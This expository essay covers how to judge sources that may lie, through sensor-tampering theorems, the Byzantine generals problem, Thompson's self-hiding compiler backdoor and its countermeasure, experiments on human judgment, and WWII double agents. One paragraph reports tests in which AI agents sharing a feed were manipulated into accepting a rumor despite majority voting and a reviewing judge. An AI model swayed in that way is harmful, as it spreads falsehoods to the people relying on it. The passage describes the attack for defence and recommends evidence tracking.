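Even a source that is free to say anything may reveal something. If a guard known for lying tells the manager that the maintenance man is working for burglars, she learns little about the maintenance man, but she does learn that the guard would like him gone, and she may ask why.

### What both sides have to know

In the Chinese novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by the main road or by the rougher Huarong Road. His enemy Kongming waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao reasons that anyone who lights fires so openly must be waiting somewhere else, so he takes the Huarong Road and is caught.

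This could not happen so neatly in equilibrium, because Cao Cao would learn nothing from a message that an enemy could send freely, and he would ignore it. He lost by assuming that Kongming thought exactly one step ahead. Sobel describes a model by Vincent Crawford that allows for such mistakes. Some senders always tell the truth and some always lie, while some hearers take every message literally and others always believe the opposite. When sophisticated players are rare, they can exploit the rest with simple and predictable lies.

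Most equilibrium results assume common knowledge of the game. Salonen and Wiberg explain the idea as an endless series: everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The results differ in how much of this they need:

| Result | What the observer has to know |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the panel costs at most 99 points | How often break-ins happen |
| Using the panel costs no more than that | How often burglars tamper, and in which direction |
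| Ten accurate tips leave trust at 90% | What an enemy would gain by lying each week |
| Good news from the central bank justifies an investment of 2 | What report the leader ordered, and the chance that she interfered |
| Silence means the lowest score | That the evidence exists, and that showing it is free |
| One pass multiplies the odds by 3 instead of 5 | How many tests the seller was likely to run |

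Only the first row is safe against an adversary whom the observer has completely misjudged. The other rows also require the adversary to expect her to reason correctly, because he chooses his strategy based on what he expects hers to be. If Bruno believes the manager takes ten quiet months as proof of safety, he will wait, even if she doesn't.

Some models assume that players know things real opponents try to hide. Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019), in *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, study a country that may be building a bomb and can disrupt its enemy's intelligence signal with some probability. They treat the quality of the disruptive technology as common knowledge. A real government would classify it, and might spend heavily to convince its enemy that the technology is worse than it is.

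## Theorems on several detectors and on detectors that check themselves

The manager may never find out how good the burglars' equipment is. But she can install several sensors, so that the burglars can't determine what she believes by controlling just one. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out how much protection this gives. They usually assume the worst about what the adversary knows, but assume that he controls only a limited number of sensors.

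### Five sensors and a majority

Suppose the vault has five sensors. Each reports either a break-in or a quiet night, is wrong 5% of the time whether or not there is a break-in, and errs independently of the others. The manager believes the majority. An adversary makes every sensor he controls report the opposite of the truth.

| Sensors he controls | Errors by the others that make the majority wrong | Chance of a wrong majority |
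|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 or more | 0.12% |
| 1 | 2 or more | 1.4% |
| 2 | 1 or more | 14% |
| 3 | None needed | 100% |

With one controlled sensor, the other four are all correct 81.5% of the time (0.95 to the power of 4), and exactly one of them errs 17.1% of the time. Two or more err the remaining 1.4% of the time, so the group is still more accurate than a single untouched sensor, which errs 5% of the time. With two controlled sensors, the group is wrong nearly three times as often as a single untouched sensor.

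Hespanha, in *Sensor Manipulation Games in Cyber Security*, analyzes a game between a defender with N sensors and an attacker who may have altered M of them. He finds that each altered sensor reduces the number of useful ones by two, from N to N − 2M. The attacker removes a correct report and substitutes a false one, which then cancels a correct report from another sensor. If each sensor errs with probability e, the chance of a wrong decision shrinks roughly in proportion to

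e to the power of (N + 1 − 2M) / 2

For five sensors, that power is 3, 2 or 1, the same as the number of errors in the table. Making the sensors ten times more accurate would make a wrong majority about 1,000 times rarer if the adversary controlled none of them, but only about ten times rarer if he controlled two.

The rule describes how fast the error falls, not its exact size. Five sensors with one controlled give a wrong majority 1.4% of the time, as the table shows, while three untouched sensors do so 0.7% of the time. In both cases, two errors among the untouched sensors are enough to make the majority wrong, but four untouched sensors contain six pairs that could both err, while three contain only three.

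### When half the readings are enough

Mo, Hespanha and Sinopoli (2014), in *Resilient Detection in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, look for the detection rule that makes the fewest errors under the most damaging attack by an adversary who knows the truth, all the readings and the rule itself. If he can alter half or more of the readings, the best rule ignores them all and uses only the prior. An adversary who controls that many sensors does better to imitate normal readings than to always report the opposite of the truth. If a manager knew that three of her five sensors always reported the opposite, she could get the right answer every time by believing the other two.

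The proof divides six sensors, of which the adversary can alter any three, into two groups of three, A and B.

1. On a quiet night, he leaves A alone and makes B show readings typical of a break-in. He picks them at random, with the same frequencies that real break-ins would produce.
2. During a break-in, he leaves B alone and makes A show readings typical of a quiet night, picked in the same way.
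3. Let Q(a) be the chance that an untouched group A shows the pattern a on a quiet night, and R(b) the chance that an untouched group B shows the pattern b during a break-in. Then

   P(a and b | quiet night) = Q(a) × R(b) = P(a and b | break-in)

4. Whatever the panel shows is therefore equally probable with and without a break-in. The likelihood ratio is always 1, so no rule that uses the panel can beat the prior.

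If the adversary can alter three of five sensors, the same proof works with two sensors in A and three in B. If he can alter only two, the proof fails, because any way of dividing the five into two groups leaves at least three in one of them. Mo and Sinopoli, in *Secure Estimation in the Presence of Integrity Attacks*, find the same threshold for sensors that measure a quantity, such as temperature, instead of giving a yes-or-no reading.

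The proof also shows that the adversary must know whether there is a break-in and how the sensors normally behave, and must be free to choose which group to alter. He does not need to see the readings he leaves alone, although Mo and colleagues allow him to. He must tamper during break-ins and also on nights without one, which few burglars would do.

If the burglar can only suppress alarms, the threshold of one half no longer applies. Suppose the bank has ten of its original alarms, each of which sounds in 95% of break-ins and on 2% of quiet nights, and the burglar can silence nine of them. The tenth will still sound in 95% of break-ins. But the manager would have to respond whenever any alarm sounded, and at least one of the ten would sound on 18% of quiet nights.

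The theorem also treats the attack as certain. A Bayesian who thinks an attack merely possible should still learn from the readings. Suppose the vault has two sensors with 5% error rates, and there is a 10% chance that an adversary is using the strategy in the proof, for which he needs to control only one of them. If both sensors report a break-in, the likelihood ratio is

(0.90 × 0.9025 + 0.10 × 0.0475) / (0.90 × 0.0025 + 0.10 × 0.0475) = 117

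Without the adversary, the ratio would be 361. The adversary adds the same amount to the numerator and the denominator, which pulls the ratio toward 1, but it reaches 1 only if the attack is certain. If break-ins happen on 1 night in 100, two agreeing sensors would raise the manager's probability of a break-in to 54%, while the worst-case rule would leave it at 1%. The worst-case rule remains safe if the 10% is wrong, but most banks would be giving up too much for that safety, since they would pay for sensors and ignore their readings.

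### When all the sensors agree

In Hespanha's game, the defender's best strategy is sometimes to believe the opposite of what the sensors unanimously report, even though most people would trust a group of sensors more if they all agreed.

In one example, a defender has three sensors with 5% error rates. She is certain that an attacker controls one of them but doesn't know which. A break-in and a quiet night are equally likely. If the attacker always makes his sensor report the opposite of the truth, all three agree only when the other two err, so a unanimous report is always wrong. To stop the defender from exploiting this, he must sometimes make his sensor report the truth. In equilibrium, the attacker does so about once in 360 times, and the defender rejects about one unanimous report in ten.

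This helps her very little, reducing her error rate only from 9.75% to 9.72%. If she is less than 99.7% sure that an attack is under way, she should always follow the majority. Hespanha points out that to choose her strategy, she therefore only needs to know whether the probability of an attack is above or below that threshold, although the number of mistakes she should expect still depends on the exact probability. Vamvoudakis, Hespanha and colleagues (2014), who first published the analysis, also give a simpler rule for large groups that achieves close to the smallest possible error.

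Unanimity becomes suspicious after far fewer reports if a single fault can affect all of them. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, apply this to police line-ups. Based on earlier experiments, they assume that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. They also assume that 1% of line-ups are badly biased, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description, and that 90% of witnesses at a biased line-up pick the suspect whether or not he is guilty. Before any witness reports, they assume the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent.

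The table gives the probability of guilt when every witness picks the suspect. The last column differs only in assuming that someone deliberately rigs the line-up against 1% of innocent suspects and that no guilty suspect faces a biased line-up.

| Witnesses, all agreeing | No bias | 1% of line-ups biased | 1% of innocent suspects framed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% | 79% |
| 3 | 98% | 94% | 94% |
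| 5 | 99.9% | 88% | 86% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 59% | 29% |
| 13 | Over 99.9% | 52% | 7% |

When every witness so far has identified the suspect, the next witness has a 52% chance of doing the same if the line-up is fair and the suspect is guilty, and a 90% chance if the line-up is biased. The longer the unanimous run, the more likely it is that the line-up was biased. If the bias is accidental, the identifications gradually become worthless as evidence, and the probability of guilt returns to its initial 50%. If somebody is framing innocent people, the probability of guilt is below 50% from the ninth identification onward.

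Gunn and colleagues think this may justify a rule in the Talmud that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant in a capital case if they all found him guilty. They admit that the judges' discussions would have made their votes less independent than the model assumes, and that the error rates are uncertain. The effect is also strong in line-ups because witnesses are so unreliable that ten of them should hardly ever agree. But five sensors with 5% error rates should all be right 77% of the time, so their agreement on one night is no reason for alarm.

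### Counting routes instead of devices

M limits how many sensors the adversary controls, but he may gain control of several at once. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he controls the cable from a sensor to the panel and uses it to make the sensor's report false. A single sensor that is otherwise wrong 5% of the time will then be wrong 14.5% of the time. Five such sensors that share the cable will give a wrong majority 10.1% of the time, because the extra sensors remove nearly all the random error but none of the error from tampering. If each sensor has its own cable, with a separate 10% chance of tampering, the majority will be wrong 2.4% of the time. Even that is optimistic, because a burglar who can get at one cable can probably get at others.

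Security therefore depends on how many separate routes of control there are, and that number depends on the threat model. If one engineer maintains five sensors of different makes, bribing that engineer is a single route to controlling all five. Five identical sensors maintained by five different engineers are much harder to control by bribery, but a burglar who finds a flaw in the design can defeat them all.

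Shared routes to failure are easy to overlook. In theory, a non-prime number has a 1 in 2^128 chance of passing 64 runs of the Miller-Rabin primality test. But all 64 runs use the same computer. Gunn and colleagues estimate a 2.6 in 10 trillion chance that, over a month, a memory error will change a critical bit of the program and make it pass every number. That is more than 2^80 times the theoretical figure. Error-correcting memory can reduce this risk, but further runs cannot.

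The same thing happens when reports come from separate sources that all read the same material. In tests described in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), AI agents drawing on a shared feed accepted a rumor more than half the time, even when they decided by majority vote or when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions. The paper recommends recording which evidence supports each conclusion and which connections an agent added, so that later agents can tell repetition from independent support.

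### The Byzantine generals

Someone also has to count the five reports to find the majority. If a single panel does this, whoever controls the panel controls the answer. The bank could instead have every sensor report to several guards, who would each count the reports separately. But a controlled sensor could then report a break-in to some guards and no break-in to others.

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this difficulty as a story. The generals of an army surround a city and can communicate only by messenger. One of them, the commander, sends an order to the others, his lieutenants. Some of the generals are traitors, possibly including the commander. All the loyal lieutenants must carry out the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

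No method works for a commander and two lieutenants if one of the three is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. Lieutenant 1 cannot tell whether Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave them different orders. He has to attack in case the commander is loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, Lieutenant 2 will reason the same way and retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants will do opposite things.

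Adding a third lieutenant solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the others what order he received, then follows the majority of the three orders. If one lieutenant lies, the loyal ones still have two true reports against one false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

Coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds must be loyal. The proof reduces this to the case of one traitor among three generals, which is impossible to cope with. For example, suppose a method could cope with two traitors among six generals. Three people could then use it by playing two generals each. A single traitor among them would control only two of the six generals, so the method would cope with one traitor among three, which is a contradiction.

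This threshold is two thirds, rather than the half required for sensors, because a traitor can tell each general something different, and the loyal generals need extra reports to find out what the others heard. The observer in the sensor theorem sees every reading in one place, so a controlled sensor can give her only one false report. If the loyal sources make no errors, a single observer with five sources can cope with two traitors, while five generals can cope with only one and would need two more generals to cope with a second.

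Unforgeable signatures remove this difference. A lieutenant can no longer misquote the commander, and the lieutenants can catch a commander who signs two different orders by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues give a method using signatures that works for any number of traitors.

The method guarantees only agreement, which is less than the manager wants. If three of her five sensors send false reports with valid signatures, every guard will receive the same reports and reach the same wrong conclusion. Lamport and colleagues acknowledge that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their method can only ensure that everyone uses the same values. For accuracy, she still needs the adversary to control fewer than half the sensors.

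Lamport and colleagues assume that a general can always tell when a message has failed to arrive, and he treats a missing order as an order to retreat. A traitor who sends nothing therefore cannot stop the others from deciding. In a real network, a traitor's silence may look the same as a failed connection or a delayed message.

### A compiler that hides its own corruption

Extra sensors help because the manager can compare them. Sometimes people have only one tool and can examine it only by using it, like the driver who tries to check her fuel gauge by reading it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) explains how, in this situation, a compiler's corruption could stay hidden from anyone who reads its source code.

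Programmers write source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into binary code, which computers run and hardly anybody reads. The compiler is itself a program, so an earlier compiler had to translate its source code too.

Thompson, who received computing's Turing Award for his work on the Unix operating system, gave a harmless example of what can follow from this. In the programming language C, \v stands for the vertical tab character, whose code number is 11. To add \v to a compiler, somebody has to put the number 11 in its source code and compile it once. After that, the source code can define \v as \v, because the compiler that translates it already contains the number. Every later version of the compiler will still contain the 11, even though it no longer appears in the source code.

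A backdoor can survive in the same way. Thompson described a compiler with two secret additions. The first makes the program that checks passwords accept an extra password whenever the compiler translates that program. The second puts both additions into the new compiler whenever the compiler translates its own source code. The attacker can then restore the original source code. Anyone who reads it will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the corrupted compiler will produce another corrupted compiler.

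Wheeler (2010) reports in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it. Thompson had also subverted the disassembler, the tool the group would have used to inspect the binary. He said he had first read of the idea in an Air Force report he could no longer identify. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) traces the idea to a 1974 study by Paul Karger and Roger Schell.

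Thompson concluded that people cannot trust code they did not write entirely themselves, and that he could have attacked almost any program that handles other programs. *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (2026) supports this by demonstrating the problem across a complete Linux distribution, using a build tool that is not a compiler.

### Checking it against another compiler

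One test is to have the compiler translate its own source code and see whether the result matches the original compiler. A sound compiler and a corrupted one would both pass, so the test cannot detect corruption. Wheeler recommends doing it first to make sure that the compiler gives the same output every time.

Wheeler's solution, which he set out at length in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), brings in a compiler from somewhere else. Henry Spencer had proposed the idea in 1998. It has three steps:

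1. Use the other compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result is a new compiler. Its binary code will differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate differently, but it should do the same job if the source code is accurate.
2. Use the new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

Two compilers that do the same job should translate the same source code into identical binary code, so the final result should match the suspect exactly. If the suspect contains a secret addition, the result will lack it and won't match. The suspect compiler never runs during these steps, so it can't interfere with them. Wheeler demonstrated the method on tcc, a small compiler, with the widely used gcc as the independent check.

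The half-of-readings theorem doesn't rule out learning something from two compilers when one may be corrupt. The adversary in that theorem wants the readings to conflict, because the manager has to decide at once which to believe. But someone who has corrupted a compiler wants nobody to notice, and a mismatch would give people a reason to investigate. The defender can also stop using both compilers without knowing which is at fault.

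The method depends on several assumptions. The other compiler must not contain a secret addition that affects this source code in the same way. It may be corrupt in other respects, as long as that does not change the result. The defender also needs a trustworthy way to obtain and compare the files, and both compilers must interpret the source code alike. The suspect compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as the compiler writing the time of compilation into the file.

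To make a shared corruption less likely, Wheeler suggests using a compiler that different people wrote, ideally long before the suspect one existed, and running it on a different kind of computer. An old compiler helps because its makers could hardly have planned for a program that didn't exist yet. But it has to be a genuine old copy, and a file from the internet may not be.

A match proves only that the binary code corresponds to the source code. If someone put a backdoor in the source code, both versions will contain it. The defender has to find the backdoor by reading the source code, which is now worth doing because it accurately describes the program. The match also covers only that copy of the compiler, so a different copy on another computer could still be corrupt.

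Many software projects now use part of this approach by letting outsiders rebuild a program from its source code and check that they get the same binary. Bitcoin Core, the program that runs the Bitcoin network, has allowed this since 2011 so that people can confirm that nobody has altered it to steal their money. The Tor Browser, which hides its users' locations, followed two years later. But if the outsiders all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted binary.

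### Monitors that disagree

Disagreement between sensors can also be evidence of tampering. Without tampering, the vault's five sensors should split three to two on only about 2% of nights. If an adversary controls two of them and always makes them report the opposite of the truth, the five sensors will split that way on 99% of nights. One such split therefore multiplies the odds of this kind of tampering, relative to no tampering, by 44. A manager who looks only at the majority report misses this evidence.

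Thakore, Fawaz and Sanders, in *Detecting Monitor Compromise using Evidential Reasoning*, propose a way to do this automatically in computer networks, where intruders often disable or alter the monitors that might expose them. Their program learns which alerts normally accompany each kind of event. It then infers what probably happened from each of several sets of monitors, combining the evidence with Dempster-Shafer theory, which allows for uncertainty and conflict. If the sets that include a particular monitor repeatedly indicate a different event than the other sets do, the program flags that monitor.

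Their 2018 conference poster says that early results detected various types of tampering, but it gives no detection or false alarm rates. The method needs records of normal activity to learn from, and it assumes that only one event happens at a time. It also waits until a disagreement has lasted long enough to stand out, which favors an adversary who tampers only briefly. If an adversary controls most of the monitors and keeps their reports consistent with one another, the untouched monitors will look wrong.

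## Experiments on how people judge sources that may be lying

A program can count how often each monitor disagrees with the others, but people usually have no such record and must judge whether a source is honest, mistaken or lying. Psychologists and economists have tested how well people do this, mostly in short online studies and games for small prizes, by comparing their answers with the answer calculated from probability theory.

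### Two inspectors and a hitman

Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado (2019), in *Deception in evidential reasoning*, asked 180 people in Britain to imagine a police investigation in which there is a 10% chance that the suspect is a mob hitman. Two inspectors investigate separately, and an honest inspector's report is wrong 5% of the time. Some logs suggest that both inspectors may work for the mob, and the chance of this is also 10%. If they do, they both know whether the suspect is the hitman and always lie, accusing him if he is innocent and clearing him if he is guilty.

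In 10,000 such cases, the inspectors would report as follows:

| | Both accuse him | Both clear him | They disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest inspectors, guilty suspect | 812 | 2 | 86 |
| Honest inspectors, innocent suspect | 20 | 7,310 | 770 |
| Corrupt inspectors, guilty suspect | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Corrupt inspectors, innocent suspect | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,732 | 7,412 | 856 |

If both inspectors accuse the suspect, he is guilty in 812 of 1,732 cases, or 47%. If corruption were impossible, two accusations would make him 98% likely to be guilty. The accusations also raise the probability that the inspectors are corrupt from 10% to 52%.

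If both clear him, the probability of corruption falls to 1.3%, even though the mob would like its hitman cleared. The probability falls because corrupt inspectors clear only guilty suspects, who make up a tenth of all suspects, while two honest inspectors both clear the suspect in 81% of cases. If the inspectors disagree, they cannot be corrupt, because corrupt inspectors always tell the same lie.

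### What people answered

Participants first repeated the two 10% figures back to show they understood them. Each participant then saw one of the three outcomes, estimated the probabilities of guilt and corruption, and said whether each probability had risen, fallen or stayed the same.

When both inspectors cleared the suspect, participants on average became more suspicious of the inspectors. Only 10% correctly said that corruption had become less likely, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. When both inspectors accused him, participants raised their estimates of corruption too little. When the inspectors disagreed, which ruled out corruption, participants still put its probability at 25% on average.

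Pilditch and colleagues conclude that people neglected the base rates and the logic of the story. Some participants may instead have reasoned sensibly about a more familiar kind of corruption. If corrupt inspectors cleared every suspect, innocent or guilty, two clearances would raise the probability of corruption from 10% to 12%. If each inspector had a separate 10% chance of being a corrupt liar, a disagreement would raise the probability that at least one was corrupt from 19% to 69%. The instructions excluded both possibilities, but half the participants finished the whole study in under nine minutes and may not have kept every detail in mind.

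Participants showed other signs of confusion. Only 39% said that two accusations had made guilt more likely, although the question should have been easy and participants' numerical estimates of guilt rose on average.

Participants did better once they heard from sources outside the suspected pair, first a forensic expert and then an eyewitness. Corruption becomes less likely if these sources support the inspectors and more likely if they contradict them. After the expert's report, between 56% and 77% of each group got the direction of this change right. Their numerical estimates were still too suspicious of inspectors who had cleared the suspect and not suspicious enough of inspectors who had accused him. But they seem to have understood the purpose of an independent check without any training.

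### How a claim changes trust in its source

The participants in that study knew how likely the inspectors were to be corrupt, but people often have to judge a source partly by what it says. Under both standard models of source reliability, a surprising claim should reduce trust in whoever makes it. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, using characters such as Michael, a nurse who recommends either drinking plenty of fluids or taking valium for a severe cough.

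In one experiment, 131 people rated a character's reliability from 0 to 10, before and after hearing a claim. Surprising claims lowered the rating by 1.1 points, and expected ones raised it by about half a point. In a repeat with 79 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, expected claims had the same effect, but surprising ones lowered the rating by only 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from no change.

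Another experiment, with 416 people, never mentioned reliability. Some participants overheard Michael recommend valium to somebody else, and others overheard him give the sensible advice. He then told them all that a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. Across several such stories, people who had overheard a surprising claim found the next claim 0.6 points less convincing than people who had overheard an expected one. The effect is probably real but modest.

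This habit is reasonable, but it would also raise the manager's trust in a bribed watchman who reported every night that all was well.

Collins and colleagues also found that a claim became less convincing when an unreliable source made it, by 0.7 points in one experiment and 1.7 in another. That drop is justified only if the source is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. The unreliable sources included an oven salesman on commission and a five-year-old with a toy weather station (Collins, Hahn and colleagues 2015, an earlier version of the paper). The salesman would praise any oven, good or bad, and the child knows nothing about the weather, so neither gives any reason to believe the opposite of what they say. Participants who took their word as evidence against the claim were treating an undercutting defeater as a rebutting one. However, the experiments asked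 how "convincing" the claim was, and people may find a claim less convincing from a child without thinking it less likely to be true.

### Experts who went to the same school

Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, studied how people respond when they learn that sources that agree share a background. They told 100 people that three economists were each completely certain that the stock market would crash within six months. Participants then considered two scenarios in which the economists turned out to have studied at the same school and used the same models. The school had an excellent reputation in one scenario and a bad reputation in the other.

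| | Average estimate of the chance of a crash | Average trust in the economists, from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any forecast | 29% | 0.64 |
| After three forecasts | 65% | 0.62 |
| Same excellent school | 55% | 0.56 |
| Same bad school | 32% | 0.34 |

Learning about the bad school almost canceled the effect of the forecasts. Some of that drop must come from the school's poor teaching, but the study cannot separate this from the effect of the shared background because no participants heard about economists from three different bad schools. The result for the excellent school is better evidence that people allow for shared weaknesses, because the estimate still fell by ten points even though the school's reputation could hardly have made the economists less credible.

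Participants' trust in the first economist fell after her forecast and then recovered as the others agreed with her, although she had said nothing more. The recovery is justified if the economists are independent, but if one person had arranged all three forecasts, the same reasoning would help the deception succeed. Participants corrected their estimates when Madsen and colleagues pointed out the connection between the economists, but the study did not test whether they would have looked for a connection themselves.

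### Evidence that a source leaves out

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested whether people allow for evidence that they know a source has withheld. A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants had to estimate their average. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers that fit the guess. If there were fewer than three, it added others to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before they could begin.

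In one round, the first number was 150. Participants who guessed high then saw 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best estimate for each was 70, and the best estimate of the average was

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Averaging only the four visible numbers gives 130. A control group of 38 people, who saw the two 70s on the screen, gave an average answer of 110. The 74 people who had to work out the 70s averaged 119. Over all eight rounds, leaving numbers off the screen moved people's answers roughly halfway from the correct estimate to the average of the numbers they could see.

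In three versions of the experiment, about 60% of participants usually either allowed fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely, rather than making a partial allowance. Six earlier rounds with feedback made no difference. An on-screen reminder to consider the numbers they could not see cut the error by about half, which suggests that many people had not thought of those numbers at all.

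Enke also found that people ignored the missing numbers more often when the visible ones were harder to average, even though the missing ones were just as easy to work out. A guard busy interpreting a crowded panel might likewise fail to notice that one sensor has reported nothing. A printed list of the sensors that should have reported could be enough to prevent this.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which a sender held private information and could show it to a receiver or withhold it. Senders showed favorable information and withheld the rest. In theory, receivers should then treat silence as bad news, but many were not skeptical enough unless they had repeated feedback. Senders' stated expectations of how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more leniency withheld more.

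Such leniency could lead buyers to overrate alarms in the example of makers who can hide their test certificates. If buyers assumed that an alarm without a certificate had scored 2.5 out of 5, instead of 1, makers whose alarms scored 1 or 2 would hide their certificates. The hidden scores would average 1.5, so buyers would overrate those alarms by one point on average.

Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2019), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, describe research by Alan Mathios that seems to show something similar in American supermarket sales of salad dressing. Before the law required nutrition labels, low-fat dressings carried them and many high-fat ones did not. Sales of the fattiest dressings fell after labels became compulsory, so shoppers had apparently not inferred the fat content from the missing label.

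### Senders who can go back on their word

In experiments by Fréchette and colleagues, a receiver guesses the color of a ball drawn from an urn with one red ball and two blue ones. The receiver wins $2 for a correct guess, and the sender wins $2 whenever the guess is red. Before seeing the ball, the sender publicly announces a rule for reporting its color, such as saying "red" every time the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. In some versions, there is a known chance that the sender can look at the ball and secretly change the rule.

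When senders can lie, the theory predicts that receivers learn more as the announced rule becomes more likely to apply, because without it they have no reason to believe a sender who always wants them to say "red". When senders can only tell the truth or withhold it, the theory predicts that receivers learn less as the rule becomes more likely to apply. A sender not bound by a rule has to reveal everything, because receivers will treat silence as bad news, but a sender bound by a rule can commit in advance to being vague. In the later version of their paper, Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021) report that the amount of information senders conveyed changed in the predicted direction in both cases. Receivers also paid more attention to the announced rule when it was more likely to apply, so they adjusted to the risk of tampering.

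Receivers' adjustments were imprecise even when there was no such risk. In a version with 70 people and a rule that always applied, receivers could have calculated the probability of red from the rule and the message. When it was above 50%, they should have guessed red every time, but they did so only 57% of the time. When it was below 50%, they still guessed red 11% of the time. In many cases the probability was close to 50%, so a wrong guess made little difference on average, but some receivers guessed blue even when red was almost certain.

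The wording of the message also influenced participants' guesses. When red was at least as likely as blue, they guessed red 62% of the time if the message was "red" and 38% if it was "blue". When red was less likely, the figures were 21% and 5%. Participants could work out from the announced rule how strongly each message favored red or blue, so the word itself should have made no difference.

### Telling people how many sources lie

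A natural remedy is to give people the missing number. Knapp and Stelzeneder (2026), in *The impact of misinformation on consumer choices*, tried this with 200 envelopes, half containing $5 and half empty. Each went to a sender, who would earn $3 if the final recipient opened it. Full envelopes were always labeled as containing $5, and senders chose whether to put the same label on an empty one. Because 57% chose to lie, an envelope with that label had a 64% chance (1 / 1.57) of containing $5.

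The 365 recipients named the lowest price at which they would sell such an envelope. They also priced a lottery ticket with the same chances and prizes, and the difference between the two prices measured their error. Some recipients learned the share of liars, some could use a slider that did the probability calculation for them, and some had both. Neither the information nor the slider, alone or together, significantly reduced the errors overall.

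The advice did help men, people with more education and people who scored well on a test of careful reasoning. This might mean it works only for people who can use it, but when an experiment finds no overall effect, some subgroups may appear to benefit by chance. Other kinds of help may work better. Knapp and Stelzeneder cite an experiment by Akesson and colleagues (2023), in which fake online reviews cost shoppers about 12 cents for every dollar they spent, and teaching them about such reviews cut the loss by nearly half.

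### Too trusting or too suspicious?

People were sometimes too suspicious and sometimes not suspicious enough, even within one study. The inspectors' audience was too suspicious after two clearances and not suspicious enough after two accusations. Fréchette and colleagues review earlier games in which receivers believed unverifiable messages too readily, but in their own experiments receivers were too skeptical when lying was possible and the announced rule was fairly likely to apply.

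One explanation is that people hold a moderate level of suspicion and adjust it too little. In the inspectors' case, the correct probability of corruption ranges from zero to 52%, depending on what the inspectors report. Someone who answered 25% every time would seem too suspicious after a disagreement and too trusting after two accusations. The receivers who guessed red 57% of the time instead of always, and 11% instead of never, fit the same pattern. If this is right, telling people to be more suspicious in general would correct some errors and worsen others.

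It does not explain why people overlook missing evidence. Enke's participants knew exactly what the computer was doing, but many seem to have forgotten that some of the evidence was missing. Overlooking missing evidence is the more worrying weakness for people who depend on an alarm, because a suppressed alarm leaves nothing on the panel to make them suspicious.

Whether someone counts as gullible also depends on how honest senders are assumed to be. If every sender in the envelope game had cared only about money, all would have lied, and the chance of finding $5 would have been 50% regardless of the label. But 43% chose not to lie, so recipients were right to give the label some credit. Receivers in the earlier games may look too trusting partly because economists compared them with a theory in which people never tell the truth at their own expense. This is a weaker defense of trusting professional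 burglars, who have already shown that they don't mind cheating.

### What small stakes and stated odds leave out

Most of these experiments gave participants the information that is hardest to get. Pilditch and colleagues told them that there was a 10% chance of corruption and described exactly how corrupt inspectors would behave. The vault's manager has to work out both the probability and the behavior herself. Mentioning the risk also prompts people to consider it, so we can learn little from these studies about how people judge an alarm when it has not occurred to them that a burglar might control it.

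The deceivers in these experiments were also simple. The corrupt inspectors lied every time, and Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who tells the truth for a while to protect a longer deception. In the envelope game, real people chose whether to mislead, but they chose only once and for $3. In a pilot study that offered $5, 73% of senders lied, compared with 57% for $3, although the difference may be due to chance.

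The participants were mostly students and online volunteers. Those who judged the inspectors earned £1.30 for taking part, and those in Enke's study could win at most €18 for an estimate. Trained investigators with more at stake might do better, but extra effort may not be enough. When Enke made the visible numbers harder to average, participants spent longer on the task but overlooked more of what was missing.

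## Case histories from espionage and sabotage

Intelligence officers have training, months or years to study each source, and far more at stake than €18. Cases where they misjudged a source can show how people respond to a warning they would rather not believe.

### Germany's agents in Britain

In 1940 the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, sent spies to Britain to prepare for an invasion. Tavares (2001), in *Operation Fortitude*, counts 21 of them. Twenty surrendered or were captured, and the other killed himself. MI5, Britain's security service, had some of the captured spies keep reporting to Germany under its direction.

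J. C. Masterman, an Oxford historian, led the committee that approved what Britain's double agents sent to the Germans, and he wrote a secret report on its work in 1945. Masterman (1972), in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945*, claimed that for most of the war "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country". His committee met every week to decide which true facts the agents could give away, so that the Germans would trust them and believe a later deception. If the Germans asked an agent about a factory, MI5 sent him or a stand-in to look at it, so that his report contained what a real spy would have noticed.

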